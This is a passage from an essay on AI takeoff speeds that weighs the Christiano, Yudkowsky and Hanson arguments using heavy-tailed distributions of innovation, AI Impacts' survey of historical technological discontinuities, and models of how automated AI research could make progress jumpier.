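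Christiano's argument holds even without a ceiling, as long as the tail is thin enough that only small improvements remain after many attempts. Under the exponential distribution, the next record adds 13 percent on average after 1,000 draws and 7 percent after a million. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, the next record is on average three times the old one, no matter how many draws came before. If AI research had a tail like that, heavy investment alone would not prevent jumps.

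Christiano's argument also assumes that people improve what they care about. Humans became far better than chimpanzees at building technology after a fairly small change in their brains, but evolution hadn't been selecting for technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that the human example still proves that some small design changes add many abilities at once, whatever process finds them. The example shows that such changes can exist, but not how often developers will find them or whether weaker versions will come first.

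Christiano says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. This exception fits the model well, because the number of draws would rise so fast that even a thin tail could give a noticeable jump.

Continuous progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Christiano predicted in 2018 that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

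According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's case revisits and adds to older arguments by Hanson. Hanson relies on research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, so he thinks one AI team is unlikely to find an improvement large enough to leave everyone else behind.

Most of the value can come from small innovations even when the tail is heavy. If the value of innovations follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the largest 10 percent account for 46 percent of the total. The other 90 percent supply 54 percent, yet each new record is on average three times the last. To estimate how large the jumps will be, we need to know the exponent, and the share of value from small innovations is only weak evidence of it.

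Hanson proposes using citations to test whether advances in machine learning are unusually uneven in size. If they are, citations to its papers should be unusually uneven too. Hanson cites a study in *Science* which found that citations in different fields follow nearly the same lognormal curve once each paper's count is divided by its field's average, and expects machine learning to fit the pattern. Hanson acknowledges that a paper's citations might depend on how its advance ranks within the field rather than on how large it is. Fields would then have similar citation curves even if some had much larger jumps.

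In the same post, Hanson responds to Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. He argues that one large advance shouldn't much change our estimate of the distribution of advances, just as one large earthquake doesn't much change our estimate of the distribution of earthquakes. The argument is good if we already believe the tail is heavy, as it is for earthquakes. But if we had estimated a thin tail, one sufficiently large event would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. For example, the speedrun's 92nd record would have been practically impossible under an exponential distribution fitted to the previous 70.

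Hanson assumes that innovations raise capability in small jumps, but he accepts huge jumps in the speed of progress from innovations that speed up innovation itself. Overcoming Bias' *Meta Is Max* lists four of these: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. Each made innovations accumulate at least sixty times as fast, although it hardly raised capability at first. The first farmers, for instance, were not much better at getting food than the hunters before them. Overcoming Bias' *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* also contrasts steady innovation on the largest scales with rare, very large changes in its rate.

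Hanson thinks one small team would need more than a fast rate of progress to overtake the world. According to *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), the team must also find a big improvement in its system's architecture, or reach a size at which the system suddenly works much better. It must then quickly find more such improvements while everyone else makes much less progress. A heavy tail makes the first discovery more plausible, but it doesn't explain why competitors can't copy it.

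Yudkowsky assumes that the effects of improvements are heavy-tailed, but not necessarily the improvements themselves. AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky comparing general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". A limit on how much each technique can improve a model's loss would not rule out such a jump, because a small change in loss could still add an important ability.

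There is some evidence that improvement sizes are heavy-tailed. *One process* ranks improvements by size and finds a pattern close to Zipf's law, under which the second largest is half the size of the largest and the third largest is a third of its size. This corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 1, so with ten times as many draws, the largest improvement would typically be ten times as large. A short ranked list is weak evidence, though, because a lognormal distribution can look almost the same.

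Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test in advance. Christiano complained in the debate that it predicts dramatic events at the end but few before then. Yudkowsky gave several historical examples but conceded that historians may focus on the more interesting cases.

### Jumps in other technologies

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to measure how common such cases are by examining 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives. The group called an advance a discontinuity if it arrived at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and a large one if it arrived at least a hundred years ahead.

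AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of the calculation. A technology has been improving by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers usually extended past trends as straight lines or exponential curves. They called a jump robust if they judged it to be clearly outside the trend.

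| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All, at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Large, at least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities. Some affected more than one trend, and the table gives one figure for each.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
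|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
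| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapon delivery | 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Seven of the ten jumps involved a new kind of technology, counting the telegraph cables and the early stone pyramid. The other three were extreme versions of existing ships, guns and bridges. This fits the idea that large jumps come mostly from new search spaces.

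Two of those three also support Christiano's point that people make steadier progress on what they care about. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built them earlier but had little reason to. Across the survey, trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Measures closer to a product's main purpose had only two discontinuities in six trends.

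AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, starting from about 90 suggestions. Of the trends it studied, 32 percent had a large, robust discontinuity, and this share is therefore a rough upper limit for technology in general. On average, these discontinuities made up 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

The results also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially. If we extend that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400.

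According to Grace, 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. We'd expect this pattern if the jumps came from new search spaces, because the first success in a new space leaves many further improvements to find. A single lucky draw below an old ceiling would instead slow later progress, since it uses up much of the remaining room for improvement.

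Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a 2008 rating that was about four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that made an important advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years.

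A ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If a measure grows 4.1-fold a year, as training compute has, ten years of progress is a 1.3-million-fold increase. Brunborg's speedrun record, which cut the training time sixfold, equaled roughly three years of progress at the contest's pace since early 2025, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI therefore doesn't rule out jumps large enough to surprise companies or governments.

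### When research becomes cheap

Automated research would increase the number of draws, and a sudden increase could itself cause a jump. If α is 2, going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the average best result by only 3 percent, because the best of 1,000 is already close to the ceiling. If α is 20, the same increase raises it by about 65 percent, from 31 to 51 percent of the range. Progress would be smooth if the number of agents grew over a decade, but abrupt if the same growth happened within a month.

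After that, a fixed search space runs out faster. With an α of 5, it takes about 65,000 attempts to bring the average shortfall down to a tenth of the range. That would take about 65 years at 1,000 attempts a year, but only 24 days at a million a year. Further attempts would add little, so new search spaces would become the main source of jumps.

More research attempts per year could make overall progress more uneven, even though every space has a ceiling. At 1,000 attempts a year, people are still improving one technology when the next appears, so the gains overlap. At a million a year, the state of the art would rise quickly after each new discovery and then stay almost level until the next one. If agents also found new spaces more often, the plateaus would be shorter and progress would be faster overall.

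Whether agents can find new spaces depends partly on how quality varies across the possible designs. *Landscape shrouded in clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes three cases. If the quality of each design is independent of all the others, intelligence helps a researcher only to remember what people have already tried. If designs have similar quality only when they are close variants of each other, past results help a researcher choose among designs close to those already tested. If there is a deeper pattern, a researcher can use it to predict the quality of designs very different from any already tested.

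Attempts that take few resources help in all three cases, but the last is the only one in which a clever researcher can jump to a distant region with good reason to expect success. The evidence on AI agents is mixed. Prime Intellect's agents failed to improve on the speedrun baseline when they could test only novel ideas, but OpenAI's models found a new approach to matrix multiplication.

Testing can also slow the process. If a new architecture shows its advantage only in large training runs that take months, a million agents can't explore it in 24 days. But they could prepare many candidates in the meantime, and the first successful large run might combine a new search space with a backlog of small improvements.

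Money could be another constraint. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* explains that automating research would remove the limit set by the number of human researchers, but that companies may also need a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of each innovation. If a better method appears every few weeks, no company has long to profit from its own. Cheap research lowers the cost to recover, but large training runs may remain expensive. Companies might then skip small improvements and pay only to test ideas that could give them a long lead.
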